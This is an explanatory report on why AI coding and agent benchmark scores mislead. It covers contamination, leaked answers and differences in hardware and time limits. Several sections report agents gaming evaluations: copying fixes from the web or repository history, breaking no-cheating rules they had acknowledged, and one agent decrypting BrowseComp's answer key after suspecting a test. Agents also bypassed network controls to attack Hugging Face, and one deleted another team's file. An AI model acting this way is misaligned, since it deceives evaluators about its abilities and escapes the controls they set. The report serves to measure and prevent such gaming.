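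A second approach is to choose code whose licence may deter companies from training on it. The public tasks in SWE-bench Pro come from projects under the GPL, a licence that requires derived software to carry the same terms (*OwlPath*, 2026). OpenAI's probes found fewer and milder cases of contamination there than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution. The licence may have helped, but the benchmark was also newer. The protection was still incomplete. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both mention signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro in the notes to their announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

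Fresh tasks offer stronger protection, but only for a short time. Benchmark operators have to keep collecting and checking new ones, which leads to small sets of uneven quality. Older models also drop out of the comparison unless someone runs them again. For example, SWE-rebench's February table has no scores for dozens of earlier models.

Private tasks can stay useful for longer, but they are expensive to obtain. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of only ten tasks, built on code licensed from companies. Private tasks also don't stay entirely secret when a closed model is tested, because they must be sent to the company that runs it.

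The biggest drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't inspect them. Researchers found many of the grading errors in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because the tasks and tests were public, and private benchmarks may have just as many errors. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE benchmark, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5 percent. OpenAI did not disclose the tasks or how it had checked them, so a reader can't tell whether the gain reflects better programming or a flaw in the tests.

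*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) offers a compromise between publishing a benchmark's tasks and keeping them private. Engineers wrote 100 new tasks for existing open-source projects. Pigott released 24 of them, with their graders and results, and kept the other 76 private. Outsiders can check the quality of the released tasks, but they have to trust that the others are similar. The split could also help detect contamination later. If new models improve much more on the public tasks than on the private ones, a likely reason is that they saw the public tasks in training.

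For benchmarks that are already public, Ganhotra proposes that leaderboards publish their leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. OpenAI did not release its task-by-task labels for SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro, so other researchers can't calculate such a score from its audits.

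## Benchmark answers reached during the run

An agent can find a benchmark's answers while it works, even if its model wasn't trained on them. This is run-time leakage. The answers may be on a web page, in a newer release of the software the agent is repairing, or in a file left in its container by mistake. Fresh tasks, the usual protection against memorised answers, do little to prevent this leakage. If programmers fixed a bug last month, a model released before then can't have learned the fix in training, but an agent using that model can look it up online.

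Looking up an existing fix is a normal part of a programmer's job, and many task prompts don't forbid it. NIST's *Background* to CAISI's findings therefore defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the prompt ruled out a shortcut or the model understood that it was off limits. By this definition, the fault may lie entirely with the evaluation harness, but the score is still misleading. Models that keep to the intended task are also at a disadvantage when compared with models that copy.

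### Where the answers come from

Agents most often reach benchmark answers through the public web. It holds past bug fixes, hacking-contest competitors' explanations of how they solved each challenge, and copies of the benchmarks themselves. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-assistant company Cursor, Jain describes an agent that found a copy of SWE-bench showing both the hidden tests and the reference solution.

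Sites that distribute software packages are a less obvious source of answers. CAISI allowed internet access during its SWE-bench Verified runs so that agents could install the software their tasks required. OpenAI's o3 sometimes used that access to install the latest release of the library it was supposed to fix, then read the repaired code. At other times it read the newest version on GitHub. CAISI found that o3 had passed two of 498 tasks with the help of newer code, and found no such cases for the four other models it checked.

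A repository also stores the history of its changes. Some SWE-bench containers held the old code with a history that ran past the date of the fix, so the solution was in the container from the start. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history, but Cursor was still using containers from before then. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 read later changes, but never saw it read the one that fixed its own task.

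Other leaks come from mistakes in how the environment was built. CAISI discovered that agents had found the secret string for a Cybench task in a configuration file. In a task about jq, a data-processing program, the container included a copy of jq with the bug already fixed, though not the answer itself. When the agent failed to reproduce the bug, it concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

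Web searches can also leak partial information. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides search leaks into three levels. At the lowest level, the search results include web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or the question's number. At the middle level, the agent finds material about the question that narrows its search. At the highest level, the agent finds the answer and only has to copy it. An audit that checks only for copied answers will miss the first two levels.

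### Cursor's sealed reruns

Cursor measured how much SWE-bench scores depend on these leaks. It first had an auditing agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at its highest reasoning setting, Max. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the trial had passed. It concluded that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of the successful trials. In 57 percent of all transcripts, the agent found the merged change or the repaired file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 percent, it took the fix from the repository's history.

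Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a stricter evaluation harness that deleted the history before each trial, restored it only for grading, and blocked network access except to an approved list of package sites. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

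The rerun was needed to measure how much copying raised Opus 4.8's score, because the audit only measured how often the model copied. Opus 4.8 originally scored 87.1 percent, and 63 percent of its passes, worth about 55 points, included a retrieved fix. If the model had been unable to solve any of those tasks alone, its score would have fallen to about 32 percent in the rerun. The score fell by only 14 points, so the model could probably solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the fix.

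Even the 14 points are a rough estimate. Blocking the network also cuts the agent off from documentation and discussions of similar errors, which a programmer could legitimately use, so some of the drop may reflect lost help. Opus 4.6's small drop suggests that the stricter harness didn't make the tasks much harder in themselves, though that model may have used the web less. The estimate could also be too low, because the package sites stayed open, and o3 had obtained repaired code through a package manager in CAISI's runs. Agents also tried to find existing fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

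Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells Composer, which competes with the other models it tested, and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But the main result is unfavorable to Cursor, since Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro of any model in the study. Jain also says that Cursor doesn't treat Composer's standard score there as reliable.

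The stricter harness also changed the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, including these seven:

| Model and reasoning setting | Standard harness | Rank | Stricter harness | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 3 | 80.5% | 3 |
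| Claude Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.5% | 8 | 74.4% | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 9 | 71.6% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 10 | 75.2% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 15 | 76.1% | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.3% | 18 | 74.2% | 15 |

Composer fell from the middle of the list to the bottom, while Opus 4.6 Max climbed seven places. In the stricter harness, the ten entries from 8th to 17th place are within 3.5 points of each other, so their order may be partly due to chance.

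Opus 4.8 Max beat Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points in the standard harness. When Cursor restricted access to the known fixes in the stricter harness, the lead fell to 6.0 points, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappeared.

Leakage can also make one model's lead over another look smaller. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max led Composer by 12.4 points in the standard harness and by 19.0 points in the stricter one. The open environment had raised both models' scores, but it had raised Composer's more.

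### Cheating on Cybench

Cybench's challenges come from past hacking competitions, and many have public write-ups. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested how often agents use those write-ups. The study ran 22 models from seven companies on 23 medium-difficulty challenges. All the models used the same scaffold, with a command line and web search, and had up to 30 minutes for each challenge.

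Each model attempted every challenge once under each of three prompts, which produced 1,518 transcripts. The first prompt didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution. The third listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. A judging model read each transcript, a program searched them for suspicious commands and queries, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers left out 23 transcripts of Grok 4.20 under the second prompt because in most of them the agent stopped almost immediately.

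Under the first prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks, but 78 of the 210 passes (37.1 percent) involved cheating. Without those passes, the rate was 26.1 percent. Every model except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which passed no tasks, tried to cheat, nearly always by searching the web for the particular challenge.

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating, but the models could probably have solved some of the challenges they cheated on unaided. Under the strictest prompt, the same 22 models passed 34.4 percent of the tasks without cheating, about 8 points more than they did without a warning. Compared with that rate, cheating raised the average score by about 7 points.

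Counting only clean passes can mislead as much as counting all passes. Under the first prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 challenges, but only 8 of Opus 4.8's passes were clean, compared with 15 of GPT-5.5's. By that count, GPT-5.5 would seem to be far ahead. When the second prompt told both models not to cheat, Opus 4.8 had 20 clean passes and GPT-5.5 had 17. The researchers estimate that a model's result can vary by about four challenges between runs, so the second comparison shows no clear difference.

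### Why the estimates differ

Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating:

| Audit | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes in which the agent found the secret string or a walkthrough online | 4 cases, about 0.3% of transcripts |
| Stein and colleagues | Passes in which the agent used a public write-up or overwrote tests | 16 of 464 passes, 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no warning | Passes in which the agent searched for the particular challenge or looked for answers in its own environment | 78 of 210 passes, 37.1% |
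| Kouremetis and colleagues, strictest prompt | The same | 11 of 185 passes, 5.9% |

The 3.4 percent figure comes from *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, who built an auditing tool called Meerkat. Meerkat groups similar transcripts and then has an agent search the groups for suspicious patterns, because an auditor can spot some violations only by comparing several trials.

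Part of the difference comes from the audits' denominators, though these can't account for a hundredfold difference. CAISI's figure is a share of all transcripts, including failures, whereas the others are shares of passes. If an agent passes 40 of 100 trials and cheats in 4 of those passes, the rate is 4 percent by the first method and 10 percent by the second.

The definition of cheating probably matters more. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search as cheating if it named the challenge or competition, even if the agent never opened a write-up. A pass with a fruitless search would therefore count as cheated in their study but not necessarily in the other two. CAISI also warns that its tool may have missed cases.

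The agents also reached write-ups by different means, using the command line and Python in CAISI's older runs and dedicated search tools in Dreadnode's scaffold. CAISI's models were older too, and the only ones it caught cheating were o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most capable. Kouremetis and colleagues, however, found no link between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat.

Changing only the prompt changed the share of cheated passes by a factor of six in the last two rows of the table, which come from the same models, challenges and scaffold. Some of the earlier evaluations may have included a rule against cheating by default, which would have lowered their rates.

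Results for GPT-5.4 illustrate the same problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI's cybersecurity tasks had clear rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 percent of the time. In Dreadnode's study, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5 percent of the tasks without a warning, 30.4 percent with the milder warning and 8.7 percent with the strictest. The tasks were different, but AISI's figure falls within the range that Dreadnode produced just by changing the prompt.

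### What instructions achieve

Telling agents not to cheat takes little effort and worked fairly well in Dreadnode's study. The share of tasks on which a model tried to cheat fell from 33.0 percent to 18.6 percent with the milder instruction and 8.5 percent with the strictest. Opus 4.8 went from 65.2 percent, the highest rate of any model, to zero. Under the strictest prompt, 14 of the 22 models passed no tasks by cheating, but the other eight still passed at least one that way.

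The instructions worked better against web cheating than against searching the agent's own container for answers. Between the first prompt and the strictest, web cases fell from 161 to 25, while container cases rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never searched the container for answers without a warning did so under the strictest prompt. That prompt names the files and other places the agent must not look, so it may have pointed some models towards them, though the numbers are too small to tell. In seven cases, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

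There is little evidence that a warning makes any model cheat more. Kouremetis (2026), in the blog version of *Every Model Cheats*, says that the warnings increased cheating in four models. The full paper finds that such increases are within the expected variation between runs.

AI companies' own cybersecurity scores may also include passes obtained by cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the reports of the seven companies in their study and found that four evaluate their models' cybersecurity skills, but none of those four reports checking the results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated trials from its software-engineering scores for Claude Opus 4.7 but didn't apply the same check to its cybersecurity evaluations.

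An instruction also leaves the answer accessible, so Kouremetis and colleagues recommend it as a first layer of defence, alongside technical controls such as disabling internet access and using unpublished challenges. Evaluators who add a warning should give every model the same one, because a test with a warning is different from a test without one.

### Benchmarks that require web search

When a benchmark tests web search, evaluators can't cut off the network, so they can only block the pages that give away answers. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found search agents looking up benchmark questions on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Kouremetis and colleagues cite its finding that agents located the correct answers online for about 3 percent of questions. NIST reports that performance fell by about 15 percent when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face.

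Removing leaked answers to 3 percent of the questions can't lower a whole benchmark's score by 15 percent, so the drop presumably applies to the affected questions. In that case, the leak added less than half a point to the overall score. Blocking the site may also have removed some legitimate sources.

Anthropic found a similarly small effect on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find online. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 11 answers from benchmark materials, according to pkm-wiki's summary of the investigation, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*. Nine were ordinary leaks, in which the agent came across an answer in public sources such as papers and blog posts.

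In the other two cases, the agent suspected that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and found and decrypted the answer key. The password was in publicly accessible code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*. Encryption with a public password keeps answers out of ordinary search results, but it won't stop an agent that looks for them. To prevent that, the benchmark's developers would have to keep the password private.

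Anthropic then blocked the leaked sources and reran the 11 questions. According to its Opus 4.6 documentation, the model still answered 8 correctly. The leaks therefore added about 3 correct answers out of 1,266, or 0.2 percentage points.

SWE-bench Pro tasks point more directly to their answers than BrowseComp questions do. A SWE-bench Pro bug report names the project and describes the problem, and the fix is usually in the same public repository. BrowseComp questions don't indicate where the answer key is, so agents rarely find it by accident.

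The scaffold also affects how likely a system is to find leaked answers. samsen-knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, another summary of the investigation, gives the rate of unintended solutions as 0.87 percent when several agents worked together and 0.24 percent for a single agent. The multi-agent system read and wrote more text, which gave it more chances to find leaked material. On a benchmark with more leaks, some of a multi-agent system's advantage could come from finding leaked answers.

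### Answers supplied by the scaffold

A developer can also put the answer in the agent's own files as part of the scaffold, and blocking network access won't keep the model from finding it there. The clearest cases come from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where outside developers submit their own scaffolds.

Pilot, an agent from the company QuantFlow, uploaded each task's folder of tests during its setup. The developers said the upload was an accidental leftover from adapting their automated testing code for the submission. Terminal-Bench removed Pilot from the leaderboard and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

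Terminal-Bench's maintainers found encrypted benchmark solutions inside the program of OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock Labs. Encrypting them is hard to explain as an accident. The maintainers removed OB-1, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

OpenBlock had already broken the rules on time limits in September 2025, when it submitted results from runs that gave every task 30 minutes, although most tasks allowed only five. The change lengthened the limit for 75 of the 80 tasks and shortened it for three. This gave the agent no answers, but its score could not be fairly compared with others. OpenBlock said it hadn't known that this broke the rules, and the maintainers accepted that it had acted in good faith. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OB-1 returned to first place after OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits.

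ForgeCode's agent begins by writing AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. Terminal-Bench's maintainers found that in several trials the agent had downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in this file. They gave those trials a score of zero but did not remove the submission. This is their penalty for gaming by a model, although they listed ForgeCode under cheating by developers.

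Stein and colleagues used Meerkat to examine 364 transcripts from ForgeCode's submission, which led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with 81.8 percent in March 2026. On two tasks, the instruction file clearly contained the exact answer that the grader expected. One of these files included a note that an earlier run had scored zero, along with the answer it should have given. The note looks more like feedback from a graded run than text from a web page. Stein and colleagues conclude that ForgeCode's developers covertly supplied answers, though the researchers saw only the parts of the files that appeared in the transcripts.

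To estimate the effect, they replaced the result of every trial that referred to the instruction file with that of the next-best submission using the same model. ForgeCode's score fell to 71.7 percent, which would have put it in 14th place. In calculating this 10-point drop, they treated every such trial as tainted. Two tasks out of 89 are worth at most 2.2 points, so most of the drop comes from trials where the evidence is weaker. Replacing the trials also removes the benefit of any legitimate advice in the instruction file.

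Princeton's HAL leaderboard team withdrew one of its own scaffolds for the airline tasks of tau-bench because the scaffold's few-shot prompt, which contained worked examples, leaked benchmark data. Developers can avoid such leaks by taking examples only from tasks that are not in the test.

Leaked answers make a score equally unreliable whether they got in deliberately or by accident, but intent matters when maintainers decide whether to remove a submission or ban a developer. Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing trial and has a judging model review the transcripts. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, and the maintainers plan to publish the judge so that developers can check their own runs before submitting. Transcripts may show only part of what a scaffold gave the model, as in the ForgeCode case, so reviewers also need the scaffold's files.

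### Newer models and closed networks

Some of the newest models cheat much less than their predecessors. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent.

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, compared with 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent.

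The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant, so the estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The scenarios also differ from public benchmarks. In one, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. A low rate in these scenarios doesn't show that a model will ignore a published solution to its task. But the result is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding of no confirmed violations among the GPT-6 Astra passes they reviewed on SWE-bench Pro.

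In Cursor's study, the newer Opus models gained more from open access than Opus 4.6 did, so the standard scores exaggerated progress. If newer models do copy less, leaked answers will instead make scores understate progress, because a new model that ignores available answers could look no better than an older one that copied them.

Blocking network access is more dependable than relying on the model's restraint, but it works only if agents can't bypass the restriction. Faisal recounts that agents bypassed network controls in OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluations and went on to attack Hugging Face.

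In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Agents can no longer find answers on the public web, but they also can't use online documentation or other legitimate help. Results from before and after the suspension therefore come from different test conditions. To compare a new model with an older one, the company would have to run the older one again offline.

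## Hardware, time limits and other resources

Agents install packages, compile programs and run tests during a trial, so part of the gap between two agents' scores may come from differences in memory, processors or time limits.

### Guaranteed allocation and kill threshold

Systems that run containers control memory and processor use with two numbers, a request and a limit. Kubernetes, for example, runs containers across a group of machines. According to its *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, the request is the amount a container needs, which Kubernetes uses to pick a machine with enough room, and the limit is the most the container may use. According to DZone's *Resource Management in Kubernetes*, a container that reaches its processor limit slows down, but Kubernetes kills one that exceeds its memory limit.

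Suppose a benchmark recommends 4 GB of memory for a task, and the agent's program normally uses 3 GB but needs 4.3 GB for a second while it compiles. If an evaluator sets both the guaranteed memory and the kill threshold to 4 GB, the brief excess ends the trial. If another evaluator guarantees 4 GB but sets the kill threshold to 12 GB, the trial continues. Both could truthfully claim to have followed the recommendation.

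### Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment

Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6 percent of tasks in Anthropic's runs were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount and killed any container that exceeded it, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

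Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes the experiment that followed. The company ran the benchmark with one Claude model, one scaffold and six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. Three of the settings show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Trials ended by infrastructure errors | Pass rate compared with the strict setting |
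|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevents crashes. Infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 points, but the pass rate hardly changed, because most of the agents that crashed had not been on the way to a correct solution.

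Beyond that point, the extra memory makes the tasks easier. Removing the limit altogether cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the pass rate by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided error had become a pass, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the gain to approaches that only work with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

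One task, bn-fit-modify, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

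Raising a limit that two agents share changes the gap between their scores only if one gains more than the other. This could happen on the Bayesian-network task, where a tight limit favours the model that writes lean code by default and a generous one removes that advantage. Anthropic found that its other models also scored higher with more resources, though by different amounts. It published no scores by model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the limit can reverse a ranking. Anthropic also hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

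The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with 10 samples each. Scores rose with each increase in memory and were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic gives no significance test for this result, and chance may explain part of it.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed resource allocation and a kill threshold for every task, with the threshold far enough above the guarantee to absorb brief spikes. To check a threshold, evaluators can run the benchmark at both levels and see whether the scores differ by more than noise. By this test, three times the recommended amount is a reasonable threshold for Terminal-Bench 2.0. But noise can hide a real difference of a point or two, so agents being compared should have the same threshold as well as the same guarantee. Anthropic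 advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their resource settings.

### Time limits, model speed and token caps

A time limit lets a fast system take more steps than a slow one. Suppose a task allows 30 minutes, and each step takes 10 seconds for the model's reply and 5 for the command. The agent can take 120 steps. If heavy traffic slows the replies to 20 seconds, the agent can take only 72, although the model is the same. A processor limit can have a similar effect by slowing the commands.

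Anthropic has noticed its pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model's response time varies with traffic, but it hasn't measured this. It says network bandwidth and the number of trials running at once may also affect results. A company that tests its own model can reserve machines, while outside evaluators usually share the public service with other customers. Running the benchmark at different times of day and on several days averages out some of the variation.

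Terminal-Bench 4.0 tries to keep time limits from affecting scores by giving every task the same eight hours. Its maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than needed, then choosing a setting that left the scores unchanged. The engineer who had written Anthropic's study ran the calibration. The maintainers report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0 and say the leading models now rarely or never run out of time.

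The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which sometimes hit the time limit and also exceeded the cap on output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that raises the output cap to 128,000 tokens, and they say it might have helped. Some of Sonnet 5's failures may therefore come from the lower cap, even though both models had the same eight hours.

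A time limit that almost no agent reaches suits a benchmark meant to show what agents can eventually do, but it gives an agent that finishes a task in ten minutes no advantage over one that takes seven hours. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, runs each task with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, on the grounds that producing a quick first solution and improving it over time are different abilities. An agent that is ahead at one limit may be behind at another. In METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per task, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight hours.

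### MLE-bench and the value of extra hardware

Hardware is especially important for agents that build machine-learning models, because many of their experiments are training runs. With more graphics processors (GPUs), an agent can test more ideas at once. Faster GPUs with more memory let it train larger models in the same time, and a longer time limit gives it more rounds of improvement.

OpenAI built MLE-bench, a standard benchmark for these agents, from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. The grader compares the agent's predictions with those of the human competitors. The main score is the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) gave agents up to 24 hours per competition on a machine with 440 GB of memory and one A10 GPU, which has 24 GB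 of its own memory.

They also varied these resources for GPT-4o in AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle competitions. It earned medals in 8.7 percent of attempts with one GPU, 9.1 percent with none and 10.2 percent with two. These differences were within the margin of error. The researchers read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. Extending the run from 24 to 100 hours raised the medal rate from 8.7 to 11.8 percent, though the longer run also allowed ten times as many candidate solutions.

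Newer agents make much better use of extra hardware. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent from Meta that runs several experiments in parallel, with one H200 GPU for each worker. The agent attempted 30 of the MLE-bench competitions three times each, always using Gemini 3.0 Pro as its model. The table gives its average percentile rank, which is roughly the share of human competitors it beat.

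| GPUs | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

After 24 hours, the agent with eight GPUs was 15 points ahead of the same agent with one, and its medal rate was 57.8 percent, compared with 41.1 percent. Nearly all of this gain came from the first four GPUs.

The gap is much smaller when both versions use the same number of GPU-hours (the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time). At 24 GPU-hours, eight GPUs running for 3 hours reach a percentile rank of 59.9, and one GPU running for 24 hours reaches 56.8. The single GPU has a slightly higher medal rate, 41.1 percent against 38.9. Neither difference is reliable, because the standard errors are almost 4 points on the ranks and about 5 on the medal rates. At 144 GPU-hours, the eight-GPU version has a larger reported lead of 7.5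 percentile points.

Extra GPUs also help less if the agent can't build on what it finds. In a version where eight workers always started from scratch, the percentile rank was 64.0 after 24 hours and 65.2 after 72 hours, about the same as the final rank of the version with one GPU.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for different numbers of GPUs N and hours t:

percentile rank = 100g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 · log(2.631t + 1) · log(4.854N + 1)

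The formula gives 57 for one GPU and 24 hours, using base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the measured values. A second GPU raises this to 64, while a second day raises it only to 61. The formula describes one agent with one model, and two of its constants changed when the researchers switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't be used to adjust another agent's score for better hardware. But it shows that a second GPU can raise a score by as much as the gap between many competing agents.

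The paper's own headline result compares agents that ran on different hardware. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight GPUs, Meta's agent reached a percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours. CobraAgent, the strongest competitor, had a published rank of 72.7 using a single GPU. After 3 hours, when Meta's agent had used 24 GPU-hours, its rank was 71.7, so the two were about level at equal GPU-hours. The models also differed slightly, since CobraAgent combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with a smaller model. Meta's agent did have one disadvantage, because it reserved 20 percent of the training data for checking its solutions.

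### What the MLE-bench leaderboard records

On the *MLE-bench* page, OpenAI recommends the original setup of 24 hours and one A10 GPU but doesn't require it, and asks entrants to report any changes. The leaderboard has a column for running time, with values from 12 to 36 hours, but none for hardware.

Running time alone can greatly affect an agent's score. The table lists PiEvolve twice with the same models, at 52.0 percent after 12 hours and 61.3 percent after 24. If nothing else changed, the extra 12 hours added 9.3 points. Another agent, MLEvolve, also scored 61.3 percent with the same main model, but in 12 hours. It may search more efficiently than PiEvolve, or it may have had a faster machine. Readers can't tell which from the table.

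MLE-bench entrants describe their hardware in a separate file. One submission, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), used an H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, more than three times as much as the recommended A10 has. When its developer posted it in May 2026, the submission was awaiting approval because OpenAI had paused new entries in April.

### Papers with unequal compute

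Research papers often have the same problem because developers tend to run their own agent and copy other agents' scores from earlier publications. *MLZero* (2025) ran its agent on a machine with eight A100 GPUs and took the competing scores from the original MLE-bench paper, where each agent had one A10. All the agents had 24 hours, so the comparison would look fair to a reader who checked only the time limit.

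*Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports that its agent won medals in 17 of 22 competitions under a 12-hour limit, and notes that most of the leading agents on the leaderboard had 24 hours. The shorter limit makes the result look more impressive, but the agent used an L40S, a GPU with twice the memory of the recommended A10. The agent also accumulated skills over several phases of work, so the 12 hours may not include all the computing that went into a solution.

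Hours are even less informative when agents work in parallel. *Praxist* (2026) set a limit of 24 hours for 70 competitions and 36 hours for the other five, with 12 agents working on each competition on a shared pool of hardware. The paper reports a total of about 1,157 hours of running time but states that these are not GPU-hours. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) used one A10 GPU for six hours on each competition. A table listing the two results side by side would compare runs that used very different amounts of computing.

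Some papers are more careful about comparisons. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) claims the best result only among open-source agents in comparable settings, and includes a detailed comparison of the evaluation setups. Its agent also considers running time when deciding what to try next, and prefers a one-hour training run to a four-hour one if the results are similar. Such an agent may benefit most from a tight time limit.

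Cost is the main reason researchers rarely rerun their competitors' agents. Three runs of all 75 competitions at 24 hours each take 5,400 GPU-hours. At the A100 prices given in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), the hardware alone costs about $5,400 to $19,000.

### A comparison with equal hardware

Brilliantov and colleagues reran four published systems on 30 of the competitions and compared them with their own agent, Malena, which is a single long session of a coding agent with a few tools. Every agent had the same model, one A100 GPU, 12 processor cores, 144 GB of memory and 24 hours. With GLM 5.2, Malena earned medals in 62.5 percent of attempts, and the best of the published systems earned them in 47.1 percent.

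Hardware and time were the same for both, so they can't explain this gap. Malena's developers may have tuned their own agent more carefully than the others, although they fixed bugs in the competing systems and tested different configurations to reduce this advantage.

Malena and a competitor called AiScientist had equal hardware and time, but their costs differed. Malena resends its whole conversation to the model at every step, and the researchers put its model cost at $12.12 per run, about six times AiScientist's $1.95. Renting the A100 for 24 hours adds between $24 and $85 to each run, so the total cost of a Malena run is only 12 to 39 percent higher.

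The time limit still affected the result. Most of the systems improved quickly at first and levelled off after 5 to 10 hours, but AiScientist lagged and caught up only in roughly the last four hours. A 20-hour limit would have made AiScientist look considerably worse. Time limits can affect scaffolds differently for other reasons, such as how long their commands take.

### Equal hardware, equal money or equal time

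No single way of matching resources is right for every comparison, because each answers a different question.

| What the agents share | Question | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and time limit | Which agent makes better use of this machine? | Tokens used and the cost of the model |
| Total budget in money | Which agent gives the best result for the price? | Hardware, running time and number of attempts |
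| Time limit only | Which complete system gives the best result by the deadline? | Number and type of GPUs, and total cost |

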